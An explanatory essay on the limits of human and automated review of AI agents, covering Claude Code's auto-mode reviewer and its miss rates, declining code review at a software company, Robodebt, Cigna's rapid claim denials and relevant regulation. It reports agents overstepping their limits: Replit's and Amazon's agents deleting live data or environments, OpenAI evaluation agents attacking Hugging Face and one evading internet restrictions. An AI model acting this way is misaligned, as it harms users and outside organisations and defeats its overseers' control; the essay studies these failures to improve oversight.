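In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. An automated reviewer now decides on most of the actions that people used to be asked to approve. The agent can read files, and edit them inside the project, without this check. For other actions, such as running shell commands, a language model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews it again with more reasoning.

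This reviewer sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do. It does not see the agent's own account of its reasons, so the agent cannot argue it into an approval. Anthropic reports three tests of the reviewer:

| Test | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: harmless ones wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
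| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The most realistic estimate of the share of dangerous actions missed is 17 per cent, but it is also the least precise. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change. The agent then tries to overwrite the project's history, and the reviewer takes the vague request as permission. A user who is paying attention knows that she didn't mean that, but the reviewer lacks this information.

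In Anthropic's trial, an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that human testers also reviewed, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that it allowed.

Using the testers as second readers would have blocked only six more commands than the automated reviewer alone, for a total of 943. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. They caught six, so those commands seem to have been harder for people too. People and automated checkers can apparently share blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues feared an agent and its automated checker might.

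Two reviewers are more useful when they look at different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who introduced and caught each error in three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12 per cent of the sub-agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. These shares are low, but the person noticed results that made no physical or scientific sense, while agents tended to find problems in code and logs. The count leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so the true shares may be lower. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also said that "agents and humans catch different types of errors", and reviewed code only after agents had reviewed it several times.

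Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, which lets its agents work for longer without interruption. Most of the favourable evidence comes from the company or from firms that worked with it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode's reviewer with artificial cases, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on deliberately ambiguous cases in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions.

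Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Its trial therefore supports only the conclusion that software does better than people who click through prompts. The trial does not show how the software compares with a rested expert who has few cases to review and good evidence.

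An automated reviewer could help create those conditions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is dangerous. At Anthropic's measured rates, the automated reviewer would block about four harmless actions and have an 83 per cent chance of blocking the dangerous one. If the company sent the blocked actions to a person, she would have about five to check rather than 1,000, and usually one of them would be dangerous. Auto mode normally returns a blocked action to the agent instead, so that the agent can look for a safer method, and switches to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Under either arrangement, nobody sees the 17 per cent of dangerous actions that the automated reviewer allows, unless the company also checks a sample of allowed actions.

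### Which limits moved

The largest gain was in how much evidence a person can search in an hour. An audit agent increased that amount many times over, so employers willing to buy tools and keep proper records could benefit. Feedback, subject knowledge and a better screen probably help too, though the evidence for each comes from small groups or non-randomised comparisons.

Attention to a long series of similar prompts looks much more like a hard limit. It was already very low near the start of a session, and it fell further as the session went on. Adding reviewers would spread the fatigue but would not fix the low attention at the start. People's estimates of their own performance also barely changed, even after they had seen their mistakes. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, warning people about a system's bias was not enough to make them correct it.

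This favours revising the budget thesis to say that spending on review can greatly improve error detection if it is used to combine hundreds of small approvals into a few substantial cases, each with independent evidence and a reviewer who knows the subject. The evidence does not yet show how many minutes such a reviewer needs. A company that budgets six minutes per case should plant errors of varying difficulty in its own queue, compare how many reviewers catch in six minutes and in twelve, and use the result to decide how fast the agent should work.

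## What has limited human review in deployed systems

Companies rarely publish tests of how many errors their reviewers catch. Better evidence exists on how much review takes place and, in some cases, on why it fell short. The limit could be a target that rewards output, a decision not to hire reviewers, a tool that nobody built, or people's capacity. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a lower target, more staff or better software would have let people review properly. If nothing an employer could provide would have helped, the limit was people's capacity.

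The most detailed data are on coding agents, because programmers share code through software that logs each proposed change, who reviewed it and what the reviewers wrote.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the research and development staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He chose a simple measure, the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it adds the change to the shared code. The company set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools.

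The data cover 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to cover.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the number of pull requests also grew, these percentages do not show how the amount of human review changed. The table converts them into rough numbers, starting from 100 pull requests before the mandate.

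| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. The additional pull requests were mostly approvals without comment and changes that no person reviewed, which rose about ninefold. Reviewers may still have read a change carefully before approving it without comment, but they left no evidence of having done so.

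The number of commented reviews per developer stayed at three a month while the workload doubled. A lack of incentive is a more likely explanation than a limit of human capacity, because a full-time developer can manage far more than three. The target counted the changes developers merged and gave them no credit for examining anyone else's.

The company also had money it could have spent on review. Its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. If an hour of a developer's time costs $100, $856 would pay for more than eight hours of review, or nearly twelve minutes for each of the 44 pull requests the average developer submitted. He et al. advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review.

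Output barely changed when the company announced its target, which is the best argument against blaming the target. Output rose by about 12 per cent when each developer started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. A company with no target might therefore have faced much the same increase in code a little later, and would still have had to decide how to handle review. This company eventually sent many changes through AI review and automatic approval. Among changes that a human reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, so the company recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes to careful reviewers.

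Another objection is that the lost review may not have been worth much. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. The share that merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after merging one of their other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular.

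These measures would reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but would miss security flaws, outages and code that nobody will understand in two years. The case is good evidence that the company could have chosen to review more. Whether it should have depends on harms the data do not cover.

### Longer queues and unreviewed code elsewhere

The company in that study had unusually good conditions, including many new codebases, where AI helped most. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers many more teams and reports much worse results. As teams moved to high use of AI, bugs per developer rose by 54 per cent, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about problems that its product can detect. Its findings and those of He and colleagues could both be true, since He and colleagues had no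 data on incidents.

The fivefold rise in median review time and the 31.3 per cent rise in unreviewed merges, which Osmani cited, come from the same data. Faros counts a change as unreviewed only if neither a person nor an agent reviewed it, so a company could replace all its human reviewers with agents and report no increase in unreviewed merges. The 31.3 per cent figure therefore probably understates how much code is now merged without a person reading it.

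Faros AI's *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* attributes the unreviewed merges to reviewers who cannot keep pace rather than to a deliberate decision to bypass oversight. The longer review times are consistent with this explanation, but they do not show that each change takes five times as much work to review. Review time includes waiting, which grows much faster than the workload once reviewers are nearly always busy.

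A long review queue does not by itself cause unreviewed code to be merged. Teams can set their software to refuse unreviewed changes, so a missing tool cannot explain most of these merges. Faros's data do not show how many teams considered that setting and decided against it.

Open-source projects offer a check on these company data because their reviews are public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code for AI research and development from 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI use received a formal review from someone other than the author, about the same share as in early 2024, before agents were in use. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

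That gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. "Fleet operators", who appear to be contributors running many agents, already received less review than others in early 2024, when their rate was about 50 per cent. It later fell below 30 per cent. Perhaps the rate was low to begin with because many of them maintain projects alone and have nobody to ask. The later fall is harder to explain that way, and fits the view that review suffers most where one person's agents produce more than colleagues can read.

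A project could limit how many changes one person may submit. But an open-source project can't hire volunteers or order them to review, so it has fewer ways than a company to increase its review capacity. By the end of the period, the method detected AI use in only 17 per cent of pull requests. Some of the changes in the other group must also have been AI-written, so the comparison is imprecise.

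### Users who choose how closely to watch

Individual users also choose to review less, often without an employer telling them to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

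Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, or from "in the loop" to "on the loop". This may be a sensible use of attention, since users accept well over 90 per cent of approval prompts. The interruptions would be good oversight if they came when the agent was going wrong, but users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds or remembered something they forgot to mention.

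Anthropic describes the shift as a gradual accumulation of trust. It adds that Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for every action, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product. Fatigue is another plausible cause. Anthropic says elsewhere that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, and few people would want to answer approval prompts for that long. The shift could also be a selection effect, since people who find agents unreliable may quit before their 750th session. The remaining users would then be more trusting on average even if no individual had become more trusting.

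The agents are also working alone for longer, but only in their longest turns. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic thinks existing models could handle more independence than people give them, which would mean that human caution is limiting the agents. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

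Many people switched off the approval prompts themselves when they had the choice, which fits poorly with the thesis that budgets have limited human review. Some of these users may have had deadlines, and the bare prompts may have been a poor tool. Better prompts might have kept more users involved. Even so, an employer that wants people to approve every action would probably have to enforce this as well as pay for their time.

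### Robodebt and the pressure for savings

Automated systems limited or displaced human judgement long before agents existed, and official inquiries have examined some of them in more detail than they have examined any agent. One is Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme. According to the library record of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015.

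The scheme relied heavily on income averaging. Australia pays benefits each fortnight, based on what people earned in that fortnight. Suppose a woman is out of work and claims benefits for half the year, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her $26,000 income over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight when she was out of work. The system then calculates a debt, as if she had under-reported her income.

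An official with the recipient's payslips would see the mistake within minutes. Before Robodebt, officials investigated discrepancies in reported income, asking employers for pay records if necessary. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before. The Royal Commission described the automation as a set of "extremely rigid" business rules that could not depart from defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The commission found that a key factor in the harm was automation that removed the human element at the outset.

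There is unusually direct evidence that the pursuit of savings limited human review in Robodebt. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission on how far officials would go to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Checking each case would have cost money and eliminated many of the debts that the savings depended on. The government also had information about the scheme's problems. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging.

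Robodebt was arguably a failure of law that had little to do with review. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. An official told to average incomes would have calculated the same unlawful debts by hand. The commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, which a few more clerks would not have fixed.

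This argument is largely right about the averaging rule, but human checks could have done more than it implies. Officials who had to find the payslips would have noticed how often the averages were wrong. They would also have raised debts more slowly, so fewer people would have received false ones before the courts or the press intervened. They could have stopped the scheme only if someone with authority had listened, and the years of ignored criticism suggest that nobody would have. The commission's proposals therefore went beyond human checks. It proposed that people have a clear way to seek review of a decision, that the government publish business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that a national body audit automated decisions.

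### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In the Cigna case, a person signed every decision. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that a batch of fifty took about ten seconds.

The system, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis. Cigna pays if the pair is on its list and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors. The doctor could reject a whole batch of claims with an electronic signature and, according to former employees, without seeing the patients' records. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds.

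Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created PxDx, told the reporters that most of the claims were for a few hundred dollars. A denial with proper review could cost about as much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay without checking. PxDx let Cigna deny the claims cheaply instead. Muney said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he called "not efficient".

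Issuing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At ten minutes each, it would take 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. That would be expensive but possible, and Cigna could also have paid the claims, as it had done before. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it later did. An internal presentation estimated that the addition would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. It also predicted "a negative customer experience".

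Appeals were unlikely to reveal many mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer found the test necessary seven months after van Terheyden had taken it.

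Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that the system automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. Patients have already been treated when a claim is denied, and their doctor can resubmit it with a corrected code. Cigna describes the process as simple sorting that involves no algorithm or AI. It says the savings go to its clients, who are mostly employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

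The best alternative reading, based on Cigna's reply, is that comparing two codes never needed a doctor. A published rule for cheap tests, with an easy way to correct mistakes, may be better than paying physicians to examine every vitamin test. Cigna adds that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, also denies claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Either way, the doctor's signature added almost nothing to the decision but allowed Cigna to present it as a medical judgement.

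In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California took a similar view of the signature. The insurance plan promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Because the case was at an early stage, he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, without deciding whether they were. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over the use of PxDx because none of their claims had gone through it. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that patients asked the court in October 2026 to let the case cover 3 million people.

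PxDx doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, and doctors who reviewed more complex cases may also have been pressured to work quickly. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, interviewed Debby Day, who reviewed requests that nurses had flagged for denial. She cleared fewer cases than many colleagues because she read medical studies and patients' records. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She says her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. This is one former employee's account, but if she is right, her employer objected to the time she needed to catch such errors.

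### What reaches the public about agents

No body like a royal commission investigates agent failures, and most accounts come from users, reporters or the companies responsible. These accounts are also a biased sample, because there is usually no story when a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a database. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies review their agents badly, and ten of those have a public failure in a given year, compared with one of the 900 that review well. Ten of the eleven failures in the news would be at companies that review badly, and a reader might conclude that hardly any company reviews its agents properly, when 90% do.

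Cases such as Robodebt and Cigna become public selectively, so reports of them can show how review fails but not how often, and they reveal little about what successful review costs. Aviation partly solves this problem by collecting confidential reports of near misses, and companies that use agents could do the same.

#### Replit and the missing barrier

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted an entrepreneur's live records. He was attentive and had stated his limits clearly, so more time or a second reviewer would probably not have helped. He lacked a tool that would have made the agent wait for approval.

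The company's response supports this reading. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the product would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Neither idea was new, and software teams have kept test and live data apart for decades.

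A missing tool can thus result from a decision about what to build first. Replit sold its agent to people without programming experience before it had built a barrier that professionals take for granted. The user also chose to keep real records in a system he was testing, but he had less reason than Replit to know what the agent could reach.

#### Amazon and the second signature

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud division had suffered a 13-hour interruption to one of its services the previous December. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon normally required a second person to approve such changes, but employees said the engineers had not needed that approval in this case.

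Amazon blamed user error. It said Kiro requests authorisation by default, the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also stressed that the interruption affected only one service in one region. Afterwards it introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Amazon's account and the newspaper's differ mainly about whether to blame the AI. They agree that a person or an agent could make a destructive change without a second person checking it. A permission setting limited human review in this case, and an organisation controls its own settings. A human engineer with the same access could have caused the same outage, though perhaps not as quickly, but would probably have hesitated before deleting a whole environment.

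In March 2026 the newspaper reported that, after outages in its retail business, Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of AI's part in those outages. Such a rule gives review to the people most likely to spot a fault, but it also takes up their time. Suppose a senior engineer is responsible for eight colleagues who each submit 44 changes a month, the rate at the company that He and colleagues studied. At twelve minutes per change, sign-off would take about 70 hours a month, close to half the engineer's working time. If Amazon did not reduce their other work, senior engineers could end up approving many changes without comment.

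#### Hugging Face and a week's delay

In July 2026, agents in an evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the messages averaged 80 words, as they did in Magentic-One's log on presidents' birthplaces, the exchange would total about 5.6 million words. One person reading 240 words a minute would need about 390 hours, or roughly ten working weeks, to read it.

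No reviewer could have followed that exchange as it happened, which makes the incident a strong example of attention as a hard limit on review. But reading speed does not explain why OpenAI was so slow to find that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role only on 20 July. Nobody needs to read 70,000 messages to notice that agents which should be working separately are exchanging them. An automatic alarm on message volume could have alerted a reviewer, and someone with authority could then have stopped the evaluation.

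The more likely limit was therefore that OpenAI had no effective monitor and nobody assigned to respond to one. Alternatively, OpenAI may have had alarms but found the signs ambiguous among the many evaluations running at once, in which case a better monitor might have saved days but not prevented the attack. OpenAI had the money and expertise to build a better monitor, and after the incident it paused some of its training while it strengthened its controls. Whether a company would accept such a delay before an incident depends on what its competitors are doing.

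## Who pays for slower, reviewed agents, and whether competition allows it

A manager will find it hard to justify slowing an agent for review before anything goes wrong, because the accounts show the reviewers' wages every month but not the errors they prevent. Official cost estimates are little help because they assume far less review than a busy agent needs.

### The official estimate

The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) put the cost of human oversight at €7,764 for an average AI system. The study team, which worked on the plans for the AI Act, reached this figure by adding three items:

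- €6,400 a year for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time;
- €500 for extra software, for example to detect anomalies;
- €864 for 27 hours of other staff time at €32 an hour, spent on hiring, software upgrades and training.

At €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours a year, or 48 minutes per working day. In that time, the clerk who spends eight minutes on each doubtful invoice could review six of the fifteen she receives each day. Review for the agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour and sends 2 per cent of them to reviewers costs €300,000 a year, almost 39 times the official figure.

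The gap comes partly from the unit of measurement. The study priced compliance for a system that costs €170,000 to develop, and counted a €340,000 system as two units. This is reasonable for documentation, since a complex system takes longer to describe. But the cost of review depends on how many actions a person must review, and an agent that is cheap to develop can take millions of actions.

The study team acknowledged how uncertain the estimate was, since they did not know how many existing systems had too little oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems. Businesses told the team that €32 an hour was too low, but the team kept it as an average for the whole EU.

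Critics of the AI Act focused on costs other than human oversight. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the research institute whose estimates the think tank had used, replied that the correct figures were €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a new quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it, and that only a company without such a system would pay the full amount. The yearly maintenance alone costs about nine times the estimate for human oversight, although one quality system can serve several products.

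Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, point out that the European Commission left some cost categories out of its impact assessment. Human oversight was left out of the main total, so the best-known official estimate of the Act's cost, €100 million to €500 million for high-risk systems, includes no money for reviewers. The Commission's reason was that the total covered suppliers' costs, while the organisation using a system pays for oversight.

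There seems to be no equivalent official estimate for agents. In *What affordable oversight looks like*, Donaldson finds that no government has published the cost of continuously supervising agents that decide cases. He concludes that affordable oversight is still "a design argument rather than an observed fact". His consultancy, Boost, promotes such a design, so this conclusion goes against its commercial interest.

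Donaldson proposes granting autonomy by class of decision rather than to whole systems. An agent could renew a benefit on last year's terms with light checks, but a person would make any decision that cuts off someone's money. He expects some agency will eventually follow all his advice and still find that oversight uses up the savings from automation. In that case, he says, the agency should give its agents less autonomy.

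### Who pays for delay and who pays for errors

Review can be worth its price to society and still lose money for the company that has to buy it. Suppose a review costs €7.50, one in a hundred reviewed actions would cause a loss of €2,000, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × €2,000, or €12. But if customers and suppliers bear half of the losses, the review saves the company only €6, and the company is €1.50 worse off each time. It gains from review only if:

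cost of a review + cost of the delay < chance of an error × share that reviewers catch × loss × share of the loss the company bears

Even with no cost of delay, the company in this example must bear at least 62.5 per cent of the losses before review pays.

When Cigna wrongly denied a claim, the patient bore the cost unless they appealed, while the savings went to Cigna's clients. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, welfare recipients bore the losses first and the government paid later. According to Donaldson, the government unlawfully raised about 470,000 debts, repaid A$751 million and paid a further A$112 million in compensation. Those payments came years after ministers had counted the savings, so the officials who saved money on checks did not necessarily have to fund the refunds.

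Delay can also burden people outside the organization. If a benefits office holds every decision for a second check, claimants wait longer for their money. Officials who expect blame for a wrong payment but not for a slow one may therefore require too much review.

Invoice fraud is different because a company that skimps on review loses its own money. It may still buy too little review, since its manager sees late payments every week but a fraud perhaps once in three years. It may also not know how many errors its reviewers catch, and its customers know even less. If two bookkeeping firms advertise human review, but one spends eight minutes per case and the other two seconds, a customer who can't tell them apart will probably choose the cheaper firm. Publishing results from tests with seeded errors would let the better firm justify its price.

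Courts can make a company bear more of the losses it causes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations. Lawsuits come only after the harm, and the threat of being sued has less effect on a small company that would go bankrupt before it paid.

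Appeals are a cheaper way to find errors. Donaldson points out that people who appeal do part of the reviewers' work by picking out a decision they believe is wrong and supplying evidence the agency lacks. He would make appeals easy and give an agent less autonomy in any type of decision where appeals are rising. This helps only where people know that a decision was made about them and have the energy to contest it. It also shifts some of the burden of review onto them.

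### What the rules require employers to buy

A legal duty can force a company to pay for review that it would not otherwise buy, but few existing rules mention the quantities that determine whether review works. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so an employer that uses AI in recruitment can postpone the expense by sixteen months.

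When the duties apply, employers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough colleagues to share the work, but the Act sets no caseload limit or minimum review time, and employers do not have to prove that their reviewers catch errors. The Act specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

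Enforcing oversight rules also takes money. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents requires technical expertise and costly institutions that governments struggle to provide. A regulator with too few inspectors may be able to check only that a company has named an overseer.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, bases its requirements on a system's likely impact. Departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers determine the system's impact level. According to Donaldson, higher levels require more human involvement and peer review, and the highest add independent audits and continuous monitoring. Departments must also record failures and human overrides, act on what they learn, and reassess a system when its scope or behaviour changes. These duties come closer than the AI Act's to checking whether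 oversight works, although a record of overrides does not show how many errors reviewers missed.

Donaldson also describes a New Zealand law that bars agencies from approving an automated system for social security decisions unless a human is always available as an alternative. Agencies therefore need some staff for this, but the law does not set a number.

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Donaldson says the framework applies a similar approach, with tiers of risk, specifically to agents. Because it is guidance, it can recommend that companies pay for proper review but cannot compel them to.

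In Illinois, SB 315 requires audits of large AI developers. An audit could provide evidence about a developer's safeguards, but it would not show whether a business using the developer's agent employs enough clerks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists SB 315 among the transparency bills that Anthropic supported. By June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, no longer thought such laws were sufficient. He called for mandatory tests by outside experts and a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation authorities can ground unsafe aircraft.

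| Rule | Reviewer time | Staffing | Proof that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No minimum | Competent, trained people with authority and support | Not required of employers |
| Canada's directive | No minimum | More human involvement at higher impact levels | Records of overrides and failures; audits at the top |
| New Zealand's social security law | No minimum | A human always available | Not required, though appeals may reveal errors |
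| Singapore's framework | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not aimed at businesses that use agents | Not aimed at businesses that use agents | Audits of large developers |

All the binding rules for deployers require more than naming a human, but an employer could comply with most of them while having too few reviewers. The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues calls for a maximum load per reviewer, but it is non-binding. No rule in the table requires testing reviewers in advance, as Green proposed.

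### Companies that slowed down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in 2026 that no law required. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. After an agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

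By late November OpenAI had released a newer version, Astra 6.2, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI #196*). The interruption had therefore delayed the company by some months at most, and it was still competing at the frontier.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also transferred about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer works 1,700 hours a year at $100 an hour, their time would cost $25.5 million annually, and the company also gave up whatever they would otherwise have built.

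These decisions show that leading companies can afford to slow down. They are weaker evidence that companies will do so before their agents cause harm, because both acted after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Security engineers may prevent more harm than extra reviewers would, but they do not give anyone more time to check what an agent is doing.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone leaves development to less careful ones. Six months after the change,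 Anthropic did pause some of its work following a specific failure.

### When an opponent punishes delay

The case against slowing agents down is strongest where someone gains from every minute of delay. In the European Commission's consultation before it drafted the AI Act, some respondents warned that human oversight could do harm where systems must respond very fast, for example to avoid an accident.

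In cyber defence, for example, an intruder's agent can copy thousands of files while a defender's request to block it waits six minutes for review. But many defensive actions are easy to reverse. Software can disconnect a laptop that seems infected at once, and a person can reconnect it an hour later if the alarm was false. Wiping the laptop, or attacking the computer from which the intrusion seems to come, is much harder to undo. The need for speed therefore justifies letting software contain an intrusion without review, but not letting it retaliate.

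Military planners similarly argue that a force that waits for approvals will lose to one that does not. This holds for the C-RAM gun, but not for the reported target lists in Gaza, where commanders seem to have imposed most of the time pressure themselves. Attacking the wrong building also brings no military advantage, however quickly staff approve the attack.

Most office agents face no opponent who would exploit a delay, though a supplier may be annoyed to be paid at five o'clock instead of noon. The pressure on the company comes from rivals that offer the same service for less.

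### A constraint on each company and a choice for all of them

Suppose two firms sell bookkeeping done by AI agents. If both pay for proper review, each earns €8 million a year. If neither does, mistakes drive away some customers, and each earns €6 million. If only one pays for review, it earns €3 million and its cheaper rival earns €10 million. Each firm earns more by skipping review whatever the other does, so both skip it and earn €6 million. A rule requiring both to pay for review would raise each firm's earnings to €8 million and make their services safer.

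In this example, competition constrains each firm, and a manager who says "we can't afford this alone" is right. But anyone who can bind both firms, such as a government or an industry body with real penalties, can still choose the outcome.

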